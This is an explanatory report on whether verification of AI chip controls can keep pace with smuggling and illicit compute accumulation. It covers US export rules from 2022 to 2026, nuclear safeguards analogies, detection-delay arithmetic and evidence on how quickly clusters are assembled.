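# Can AI Governance Keep Pace with Illicit Compute Acquisition When Verification Is Slow?

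## AI chips, the controls on them, and what verification means

Compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, comes mainly from specialised AI chips, and several governments now try to govern AI by controlling those chips. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Researchers have also proposed international agreements under which states would limit their own AI development and let other states check their compliance. Both approaches depend on verification, the checks an enforcer uses to learn whether chips are where their owners say they are and are being used as their owners say. These checks can be slow, and a rule fails if a violator gathers enough chips and finishes using them before anyone notices and acts.

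### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. Chips designed by the American company Nvidia supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Google and Amazon design their own chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of these companies' designs. Huawei's Ascend chips, which are made in a separate manufacturing chain, made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost about $34,000 at launch. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. One chip is small and easy to lose track of, but ten thousand need a building to house them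 and about ten megawatts of power, before cooling.

Large buyers mostly get their chips inside servers, which are computers built around several AI chips (commonly eight), with ordinary processors, memory and networking. A cluster is many servers joined by links fast enough for them to work on one job as a single machine.

Clusters exist because no single chip could finish a large training run in a useful time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. One chip would have needed about 318 years to do this, while 2,000 chips would need 58 days if the work divides cleanly. The count excludes the experiments that came before the final run, so developing the model took more chip time than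 this. Frontier developers have also kept adding chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, and the rest from faster chips and longer runs.

The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. An H100 at full speed performs about 10¹⁵ of them per second. The EU's AI Act places additional requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*). Ten thousand H100s would reach that threshold in about 12 days at full speed. Chips in a real cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so a month is a better guess.

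Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same processing speed. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips that Google uses, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* page counts as 2 million H100e, or 2.5 per chip. The unit works reasonably well for training but less well for running finished models, where memory and the links between chips matter more. On an Epoch AI index that accounts for both, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute alone grew 2.6-fold.

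How long a chip stays useful also matters when violations are caught late. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A chip diverted soon after release (moved from a permitted buyer or place to a forbidden one) can therefore remain useful to its new owner for years. Its share of the world's computing capacity shrinks over that time, because the capacity added worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

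### Export controls and verified agreements

Heim and colleagues argue that chips are a better target for regulation than data or algorithms because officials can count them, withhold them and trace them to a handful of suppliers. In theory, officials can also detect them. Heim and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that advanced training takes tens of thousands of chips, which "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously". That expectation was reasonable, but smuggling has cast doubt on it. Epoch AI estimates that several hundred thousand H100 equivalents reached China illicitly by the end of 2025. The number of chips needed for a given level of capability is also falling, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge. CSIS cites an estimate that better algorithms and architectures improve AI performance about threefold each year, so a cluster too small to worry about in one year may be large enough a few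 years later.

An export control is one state's decision to deny goods to another. The target state has not agreed to it, has no obligation to help enforce it, and may want the chips. The exporting state therefore has to enforce the control where it has reach, which in practice means on the manufacturer, the exporter, the resellers and the countries the goods pass through. Officials can carry out end-use checks, in which they visit a site to confirm that an exported item is there and is being used as the buyer said, but inside the target country they need the host government's cooperation. When the US introduced its chip controls, it announced that a host government's sustained refusal to cooperate with these checks would be grounds for blacklisting companies there. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) gives China as the example.

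Under a verified international agreement, states would accept limits, perhaps on the size of clusters or training runs, and let others check compliance. No such agreement on AI chips exists. Proposals generally involve inspecting the data centres a state has declared, to confirm that they contain and do what the state says, and searching for undeclared ones. Heim and colleagues sketch a more ambitious scheme, which they call speculative, in which several parties would share cryptographic control over whether a high-risk training run could start.

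Because of this difference, evidence from export controls only partly applies to an international agreement. Export controls have produced real, dated cases, but the violators are mostly companies and middlemen trying to get around a foreign government. A state cheating on an agreement could devote far more money and secrecy to it, but it would also have given inspectors rights of access that American officials have never had in China. The smuggling record is therefore much better evidence of how quickly chips can move and how slowly governments can react than of how well inspections would work when a state has consented to them.

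### The US controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first broad chip rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips and the computers containing them. BIS has said the rule is meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips critical for military advantage.

The rule required a licence only for chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Officials assumed Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that fit under the limits. According to CSIS, Nvidia could instead blow fuses on finished A100 chips to slow their connections without reducing their processing power, and it sold the result in China as the A800. It later sold a modified H100 as the H800. Former officials told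 CSIS that the loophole was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the government took another ten months to close it, until October 2023, even though nobody was hiding anything. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over roughly the same year exceeded $9 billion, although that figure includes chips with little use in AI. Because buyers in China could legally get near-equivalents, there was little demand for large-scale smuggling, so the record of it mostly covers the period after the loophole closed.

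The October 2023 rules replaced the interconnect test with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's processing power relative to its size. They also extended licensing to 43 countries to catch goods passing through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). From 17 November 2023, the licence requirement also applied to Chinese companies abroad, so a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence just as its parent did.

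The US government then both tightened and loosened its controls during 2025. In January, the outgoing Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing across much of the world. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This left companies unsure whether the older requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS published guidance confirming that it did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The government also imposed a licence requirement in April 2025 on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, but loosened its position later that year.

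In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales to China of the H200, a stronger version of the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formalized the change on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from the United States to China. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The test confirms what the chips can do, but not where they go after delivery. For that, BIS relies largely on the buyer's own security and customer screening and on the applicant's list of remote users in restricted countries.

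Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed barred from China after the H200 decision, and the presumption of denial still covered Chinese companies' purchases for use in third countries. A commentary in Stratechery's *AI Chips* collection welcomed the decision and judged that it had effectively unwound the Biden-era controls, which seems too strong. But the repeated changes to the controls complicate the inspector's job. An A100 in a Chinese data centre may have arrived lawfully before October 2022 (DeepSeek's parent company had more than 10,000 of them by the middle of that year), an H800 may have arrived lawfully before the 2023 fix, and an H200 may have a licence. Showing a violation therefore requires establishing when and how a chip arrived, as well as finding it.

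### Who does what

BIS writes the rules, decides on licences, conducts end-use checks and maintains the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist. The Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations. Companies, though, hold most of the useful information. Chip designers such as Nvidia know their direct customers and can refuse to supply them. Server makers build the chips into machines and sell them, sometimes to resellers whose customers the designer may never have heard of. Cloud firms keep the servers and rent out their computing power. The designer's records of where a chip is become less reliable with each resale.

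The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, involved most of these parties. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Commerce opened the case and asked Nvidia for its sales records. Nvidia stopped selling to the company, Commerce agents and Singapore law enforcement carried out on-site checks, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In November 2026 the departments still described the conduct as something that "may have occurred".

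### Smuggling chips and renting them

Megaspeed's second line of business was renting Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Diversion and rental can give a Chinese developer much the same computing power, but the law has treated them very differently. Diversion is the illegal movement of a controlled chip to a forbidden place or owner without a licence. In a rental, the chip stays in a country such as Malaysia, and the customer in China sends it work over a network.

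Remote access to advanced AI chips was generally lawful for years. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had advised that providing computational capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. However, BIS already considered a licence necessary if a Chinese company bought the chips itself or was to use more than half of a data centre's compute. The trade grew large within those limits. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, projected that remote access could provide a quarter of China's total AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Nikkei Asia, as cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

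On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the rules on remote access by publishing an interim final rule. The rule mainly concerns data centres, anywhere in the world, that give companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are destined for such use, and a data centre operator needs one to switch installed chips to that use later (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, National Law Review, 2026). Existing operators above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and added a licence requirement for chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion.

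The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, but a customer renting just under the limit could still complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about 155 days, if an H800 counts as equal to an H100. No one would need a licence for this under the new provision.

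BIS may also lack the authority for parts of the rule, so it is unclear whether the rule will remain in force. WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access. The bill passed the House of Representatives but has not become law. For now, smaller rentals remain generally lawful and larger ones need a licence, which BIS may grant.

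Rented chips can be both obtained and cut off faster than smuggled ones. A tenant has no shipments to arrange and can start as soon as capacity is free, which leaves little time for anyone to notice beforehand. But the operator knows which chips the tenant is using and when, and can end access the same day. A government that learns of smuggled chips in China has no comparable way to shut them off.

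## The argument and its arithmetic

How much a government can prevent by discovering smuggled chips depends on what their owner has already done with them. If the owner has finished training a model, it is too late to prevent the training. The argument that slow verification defeats controls on compute therefore compares how long a violator needs to train a model with how long the enforcing side needs to stop it.

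The violator has to collect enough chips, which takes the assembly time, and then run them for long enough to get what it wants. The two together make up the breakout time, the time from starting a forbidden project to achieving its aim. The enforcing side has to find out about the violation (the detection delay) and then do something that stops it (the response time). A regime fails to prevent a violation when:

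assembly time + time of use < detection delay + response time

### The premises

The inequality assumes that compute is of little use until someone has gathered a lot of it and run it for a while. This is roughly true of large training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's, but less true of smaller jobs such as adapting or running a finished model, where a few hundred chips are useful from the first day.

The argument also assumes that enforcers cannot stop a diversion they do not know about. That is true of export controls today, but it would not be true of chips built to shut down unless they regularly received a new licence code. Those chips would shut down even if nobody had noticed the diversion.

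The argument depends most on the premise that a violator keeps what it has achieved. A trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy and move elsewhere, so it survives even the confiscation of every chip that produced it. But a violator may instead want computing power to serve customers or run AI agents month after month. Even late discovery then stops all further use, and the violator gains only from the compute it has already used.

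Verification that is too slow to prevent a violation can still deter it, because a violator who expects to be caught eventually, and to lose more than the compute was worth, may never start. Late detection also has some use even if it deters nobody, since other states can close the route and stop relying on the broken promise. But a high detection rate doesn't mean that violations are caught in time. If inspectors check once a year and each check catches an existing violation half the time, they will catch about 97% of violators within five years, but many of those violators will have finished long before they are caught.

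In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) gives several reasons why states need to catch cheats quickly. Weak verification deters cheating less and makes cheats harder to stop. It also gives states more reason to cheat first, in case others are already cheating, which can wreck an agreement that every party would have preferred to keep. This last effect depends on states recognising that the verification is weak, which Baker thinks likely because experts scrutinise such systems closely.

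How long a breakout takes depends on its aim, which under an agreement to pause AI development might be to catch up with a rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models such a pause. In its main example, a follower six months behind the leader needs 12.0 months to catch up, but a follower whose compute equals the leader's needs only 4.4 months. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to this time, so the second follower requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the first. The inverse relation matters more here than the exact figures, which depend on the model's inputs.

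### Timely detection in nuclear safeguards

This way of thinking comes from nuclear safeguards, the system the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states without nuclear weapons are not turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. The standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty aims at "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and at deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. The agreement did not define these terms. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), an advisory group of safeguards experts spent several years quantifying them and delivered its estimates in 1977. The group offered the estimates as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

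A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive device, allowing for losses along the way. Conversion time is how long it takes to turn the material into finished metal components for a weapon. The timeliness goals say how soon inspectors should detect the sudden diversion of a significant quantity. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives these values:

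| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as pure compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

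The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary keeps the same quantities and conversion times.

The conversion times rest on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the state has already built every facility it needs, tested its processes and assembled the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. Cochran checked the shortest time, 7–10 days, against the production of the Hiroshima bomb. He worked out from shipping and production dates that Los Alamos must have made the bomb's last uranium components in nine days or less, so he considered the estimate reasonable.

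He was much less happy with the one-month goal. It is longer than the conversion time for metal, so a state could finish its components before inspectors were due to notice. He also thought both the goal and the conversion time were far too short for diplomacy. The agency's staff would not have time to report to its governing board, and the board would not have time to refer the matter to the UN Security Council. He added that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied, because the agency lacked resources and member states resisted.

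The 2001 glossary sets the detection delay roughly equal to the time the violator needs, which leaves no time for a response. The stricter doctrine of timely warning requires detection early enough that other states can still respond. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to AI. They want reliable warning signs that arrive before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage, and they trace the idea to a 1946 report by Barnard and Acheson on the control of atomic energy.

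The nuclear record offers some evidence that a regime can work despite imperfect timing. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest widely used version of IAEA safeguards. An earlier version, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. But every programme the earlier version missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. This may be partly because making nuclear material from scratch takes years, which gives intelligence agencies many chances to notice.

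The IAEA also relaxes its timeliness goals for some states. Once it has confidently concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear facilities, it inspects the declared ones less often, because the state would have nowhere to process diverted material. By the same reasoning, how often inspectors need to count the chips in declared data centres would depend on how sure they are that there are no undeclared data centres where diverted chips could be used.

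### Where the nuclear analogy breaks

Chips and nuclear material both have civilian uses, which Baker counts as a similarity between the two problems. They differ more in scale. The IAEA worries about 8 kilograms of plutonium, while 1% of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 would be 8,000 chips, or 20,000 H100e. An inspector who accounts for 99% of the chips in a country may still have missed a large cluster.

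Compute also has no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb. People argue about how much plutonium that takes (Cochran's organisation thought the IAEA's figures should be about one-eighth as large), but physics fixes the answer, so it does not fall every year. Proposals for AI usually limit the FLOP in a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the size of pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, as a current proxy for danger that is unlikely to remain good enough. As algorithms improve, a limit that was safe when states signed an agreement will need to come down.

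Chips need no conversion either. A diverted chip can run the day it arrives if a site is ready for it. The IAEA assumes that the violator has prepared everything in advance, and under that assumption the conversion time for a chip is close to zero.

On the other hand, chips still have to run for weeks or months to train a model, while a nuclear violator who has made weapon components already has what it was trying to make. Inspectors who find a cluster halfway through its training run can still stop it, if they have any means to. This makes the time of use more important in AI than anything comparable in the nuclear case.

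Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Two other differences help the inspector. The supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated than the one for uranium, and chips are separate items that inspectors can count, so measurement error can't hide a missing one. A plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel handles it in bulk and can never measure it exactly. Cochran put the unexplained difference in the accounts of such plants at 0.5–1% of throughput, and argued that at a large plant this was enough for a state to divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection.

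### How long detection takes

The IAEA sets goals for how quickly inspectors should find a violation, but the actual time depends on how often they check and how good each check is.

Suppose inspectors check every *t* months, and each check finds an existing violation with probability *p*. A violation that starts at a random moment waits *t*/2 on average for its first check. It takes 1/*p* checks on average to find the violation, so another 1/*p* − 1 intervals pass after the first check. The mean detection delay is therefore:

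*t*/2 + *t*(1/*p* − 1) = *t*(1/*p* − 1/2)

The mean delay is half a cycle if the check is perfect (*p* = 1) and one and a half cycles if it works half the time. One and a half cycles is 18 months with yearly inspections and 1.5 months with monthly ones.

The quality of a check matters about as much as its frequency. When the IAEA plans how much nuclear material to sample, it uses a detection probability of 90% for its "high" level and 20% for its "low" level. With these values, the formula gives mean delays of about 0.6 and 4.5 cycles, or 7 and 54 months if checks are yearly. So moving from the low level to the high one cuts the delay as much as checking seven times as often would.

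### How much compute accumulates

While the inspectors are looking, the violator's stock grows. If *r* chips arrive each month, the stock after *T* months is *rT*. If every chip starts work on arrival, the average stock over the period is half of that, so the compute used, measured in chip-months, is:

*rT* × *T*/2 = *rT*²/2

Most importantly, compute grows with the square of the delay. If the delay doubles, the violator has twice as many chips and has run them for twice as long on average, so the total compute quadruples.

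Suppose the inflow is 10,000 H100e a month, which is a lot for one buyer but not for a country. From November 2023 to the end of 2025, that rate would total 260,000 H100e, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling into China. If the chips achieve 40% of their full speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, each one performs about 1.05 × 10²¹ FLOP a month.

With yearly checks and *p* = 0.5, the mean delay is 18 months. By then the violator has 180,000 chips and has used about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 170 times the EU AI Act's threshold. With monthly checks, the mean delay is 1.5 months and the violator has 15,000 chips by then. Checking 12 times as often cuts the compute used by a factor of 144, to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

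These totals understate the expected compute because they are calculated at the mean delay. Compute grows with the square of time, so long delays, in which several checks fail in a row, raise the average more than short delays lower it. Averaging over all possible delays roughly doubles both totals, to about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for yearly checks and 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for monthly ones.

A more useful measure is the probability that the violator reaches a given limit before being found. The time needed to reach a limit of *F* FLOP is √(2*F*/*rc*), where *c* is the FLOP that one chip performs in a month. The table uses the same inflow and the same 50% checks, and leaves out the response time.

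| Limit on total compute | Time to reach it | Chance of reaching it undetected, yearly checks | Chance of reaching it undetected, monthly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 13 days | 98% | 78% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 weeks | 94% | 40% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.4 months | 82% | 5% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 14 months | 46% | about 1 in 14,000 |

So monthly checks are almost fully effective for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and nearly useless for a limit of 10²⁴. Anyone drafting an agreement faces a trade-off, because a lower limit keeps states further from dangerous systems but gives inspectors much less time. Proposed limits differ by orders of magnitude. Better algorithms also reduce the time inspectors have. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third in a year, a capability that takes this violator 14 months to reach today would take about 8 months a year from now.

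Response time adds to detection time, and it makes the largest proportional difference when detection is fast. Suppose a response takes three months. Under monthly checks, the violator has 4.5 months on average instead of 1.5, and uses nine times as much compute (1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP). Under yearly checks, it has 21 months instead of 18 and uses only 36% more.

The formula can also be turned around to show how often inspectors would need to come. If the breakout time is *B* and the response time is *R*, the mean detection delay plus the response stays within the breakout time only if:

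*t* ≤ (*B* − *R*)/(1/*p* − 1/2)

For a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and a three-month response, this means a check about every seven months. At that interval the response arrives in time only in the average case, so a regime that wanted to be confident would have to check more often. For a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the violator needs six weeks and the response takes three months, so no schedule of checks is fast enough. A government that wants to prevent violations in that case should focus on speeding up the response or slowing down the violator.

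### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes a single buyer, chips that start running on arrival, and inspectors whose checks are independent of one another. None of these assumptions is quite realistic, and they do not all bias the result in the same direction.

Ten separate buyers might share the inflow, with 1,000 chips a month each. Working alone, each would need about 3.2 times as long (√10) to reach any given limit, so reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take nearly four years rather than 14 months. If they all work for one government that can combine their results, the total is the same as before, and catching one buyer removes only a tenth of the compute. Inspectors would probably find the first buyer sooner, since they have ten chances, but take longer to find the last. Much then depends on whether finding one buyer leads inspectors to the others.

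Chips also rarely start work the moment they arrive. A violator planning a large training run may prefer to finish the whole cluster first. The fastest plan is then to spend half the time assembling the cluster and half using it. This takes √2 times as long as using chips on arrival, or about 20 months instead of 14 for 10²⁷ FLOP. Delays in finding a building or power would add more time.

A state that already owns its chips needs no time to assemble them, whether it takes them from a declared data centre or misuses them where they are. With 100,000 H100e, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁷ in nine and a half months. The IAEA similarly distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts that add up. Its timeliness goals are aimed at abrupt diversion. A regime for chips would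 have to cover both, but the formula *rT*²/2 applies only to a gradual inflow.

The assumption of independent checks is probably the most dangerous of the three. A violation that escapes one check is more likely than average to escape the next. In an extreme case, inspectors find half of all violations at the first check and never find the other half. The first check still succeeds 50% of the time, as in the example, but the mean delay is infinite. An inspectorate that put its success rate on first checks into the formula would badly overrate itself.

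Detection also gets easier as a site grows, so *p* is not constant. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that facilities of roughly 10,000 H100e or more are mostly detectable if nobody is actively hiding them, but that an agreement could not rule out actively hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. The violator in the example takes ten months to collect 100,000 chips. If each monthly check had no chance of finding the site until then and a 50% chance afterwards, the mean delay would be 11.5 months instead of 1.5. By then the violator would have used about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 60 times the original figure for monthly checks.

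A violator who knows the schedule can delay detection further by starting just after an inspection. The first check is then a full cycle away, so the mean delay rises from *t*(1/*p* − 1/2) to *t*/*p*, or from 18 months to 24 with yearly checks. Surprise inspections remove this advantage.

### When concealment improves faster than detection

Over several years, *p* would also change because both sides would improve. Allison and Herzog (2025) formally model this kind of race in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They study nuclear weapons and treat AI as a tool that could help states build and conceal them. But the model's structure is general, and it provides one way to define precisely what it means for a regime to keep pace.

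The model uses one score for technologies that help a state proliferate unseen and another for those that help others detect it. The proliferation score starts at 20 and the detection score at 50. The proliferation score follows an S-curve, growing almost exponentially at first and levelling off below a ceiling of 120. The detection score rises in steps, by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, because the authors think governments mostly upgrade their verification after a crisis. One of their examples is the 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret programme, which led to wider inspection rights. The gap between the scores determines the chance of detecting an attempt, which never falls below 10%. States make covert attempts at a rate of 0.05 a year.

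The result is the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years. This number is 0.17 if the proliferators' technology doubles every 36 months, 0.26 if it doubles every 25 months, and 0.40 if it doubles every seven months.

Allison and Herzog then add a detection "moonshot", with three larger upgrades in years one, three and six and sensors that discriminate better. This lowers the slowest case from 0.17 to almost zero and halves the middle one to 0.13, but the fastest case only falls from 0.40 to 0.39. This is because, in their equations, proliferators with a seven-month doubling time overtake detection after about 13 months without the moonshot and about 17 months with it. The moonshot therefore delays them by only about four months in a ten-year period.

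In a further version, states make up to four times as many attempts when they see that detection has fallen far behind. The fastest case then reaches 1.44 undetected attempts, or 0.90 with the moonshot. Slow verification raises the total both by making each attempt more likely to succeed and by encouraging more attempts. Allison and Herzog conclude from these results that upgrading detectors early matters more than making the upgrades bigger. They also conclude that when the technology is moving very fast, governments gain more from restricting it or reducing states' desire for weapons than from improving detection.

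These numbers should not be read as forecasts. Allison and Herzog call their model a heuristic, its scores have no units, and they chose the starting gap, the ceiling and the size of the upgrades for plausibility rather than measuring them. At least one of their sensitivity claims looks wrong. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest cases, but in their equations the risk is proportional to one minus that minimum, so it should fall by only about 6%. The finding about timing is more robust because it follows from the shape of the curves. A one-off improvement in detection delays the crossover for a time that depends on how fast the other side is improving.

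The same thing would happen to chip inspections if concealment improved and the schedule stayed the same. With monthly checks, a fall in *p* from 0.5 to 0.1 would lengthen the mean delay from 1.5 months to 9.5, and the violator in the worked example would have accumulated about 40 times as much compute by the time inspectors detected it.

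## How quickly illicit compute can be assembled and used

The worked example assumed that chips arrive steadily and are put to use immediately. A real violator has to buy them, ship them, find a building with enough power, install and connect them, and then run them long enough to achieve its goal. Developers and suppliers publish how long these stages take in lawful projects, and analysts can check some of these claims against satellite images. The evidence on illicit projects is thinner, consisting of sales records, loan filings and occasional sightings of chips in use, so estimates of their timing involve more guesswork.

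### Lead times in lawful projects

Renting is the quickest way to get chips. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies often rent out hundreds or low thousands of chips for weeks or months, sometimes at a few days' notice. Running 1,000 H100s for two months yields about 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips usually buys them, which takes about half a year. Meta's lead time for 10,000 A100s, for example, was six months. Hundreds of thousands of chips often require a new data centre, which typically takes one to two years. As a rough rule, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year.

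Builders have been completing data centers faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 American projects due to open in 2025 and reports a median build time about five months shorter than the older norm, although SynMax sells construction forecasts based on this data. The fastest was a Meta project that put chips in climate-controlled tents while the permanent buildings were still going up. Very large sites still take 1 to 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

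Once a building has a roof, workers still have to fit out the interior and install and connect the server racks. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates from satellite images, it assumes this work takes 150 days.

The fastest documented build of 100,000 chips is Colossus, the cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI uses to train its Grok models. xAI brought it online over the Labor Day weekend of 2024. Musk and NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and helped with construction, both say it was built in 122 days. NVIDIA adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. According to Berg and Ho's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project.

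xAI didn't start from nothing, though. It moved into a former Electrolux factory and took chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Musk's car company Tesla, as Hetzner (2024) reports in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*. The starting date is also unclear. Counting back 122 days gives early May, but Hetzner writes that xAI selected the site only in June. And the 19 days run to the start of training, which may have begun before all 100,000 chips were in place. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* reports that xAI then doubled the cluster to around 200,000 chips in roughly 92 more days. This is probably a better guide to how long 100,000 chips take to install at a site that already works.

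### What a violator can prepare in advance

A company can put up a building and connect its power while it waits for chips, so the stages don't simply add up. The assembly time is closer to:

the longer of (collecting the chips, preparing the building and power) + installation

A violator can shorten this further by preparing the building before breaking any rules. American export controls restrict the chips but not the building or its electricity, so a Chinese company can finish a data centre before it buys any illicit chips. The illicit part of the project is then only delivery and installation.

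The preparation a violator needs depends on the size of the cluster. Berg and Ho put the power draw of an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, 1,000 H100s need about 1.3 megawatts and 100,000 need about 128 megawatts, before cooling. The smaller cluster would fit in a small part of a commercial data centre, while the larger one needs a site like Colossus, which Memphis officials expected to draw up to 150 megawatts.

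China already has sites of that size. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes one in Inner Mongolia with 221 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and an estimated 123,000 H100e of Huawei chips. Since Huawei's chips use more power for the same processing speed, those 221 megawatts could run about 170,000 H100s. Another building at the site lacked only its roof in satellite images, and Epoch AI expected it to be operating by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a second site in the same region, with 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100e. Neither account suggests that the sites hold smuggled chips, but they show that housing and powering 100,000 H100e need not delay a violator that can use a site like these.

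### Buying and shipping illicit chips

In 2024, illicit buyers mostly dealt with small sellers. Reporters counted more than 70 sellers in one investigation and nearly 100 in another, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). One seller described customers ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

By 2025 some sellers were much larger. The most popular product was Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip that counts as about 2.5 H100e in Epoch AI's figures. According to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*, the Financial Times found that one seller and its affiliates had sold nearly $400 million worth of ready-built racks between mid-May and July, at $489,000 each. Lee and Li add that each rack held eight B200s. If every rack sold at that price, they sold about 6,500 chips, or 16,000 H100e,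 in a little over two months.

US prosecutors have alleged an even faster flow in a case involving the server maker Supermicro. They say $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. If those servers held the mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes for the whole case, that is about 29,000 H100e in at most two months. Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling into China in 2025 averages 40,000 H100e a month, so the single buyer in the worked example, who gets 10,000 a month, would need a quarter of that.

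Supply probably limits a large buyer more than money does. Epoch AI finds that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. But at $489,000 per rack, 100,000 H100e would still cost about $2.4 billion, less than the $8.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates as the capital cost of the Ulanqab site.

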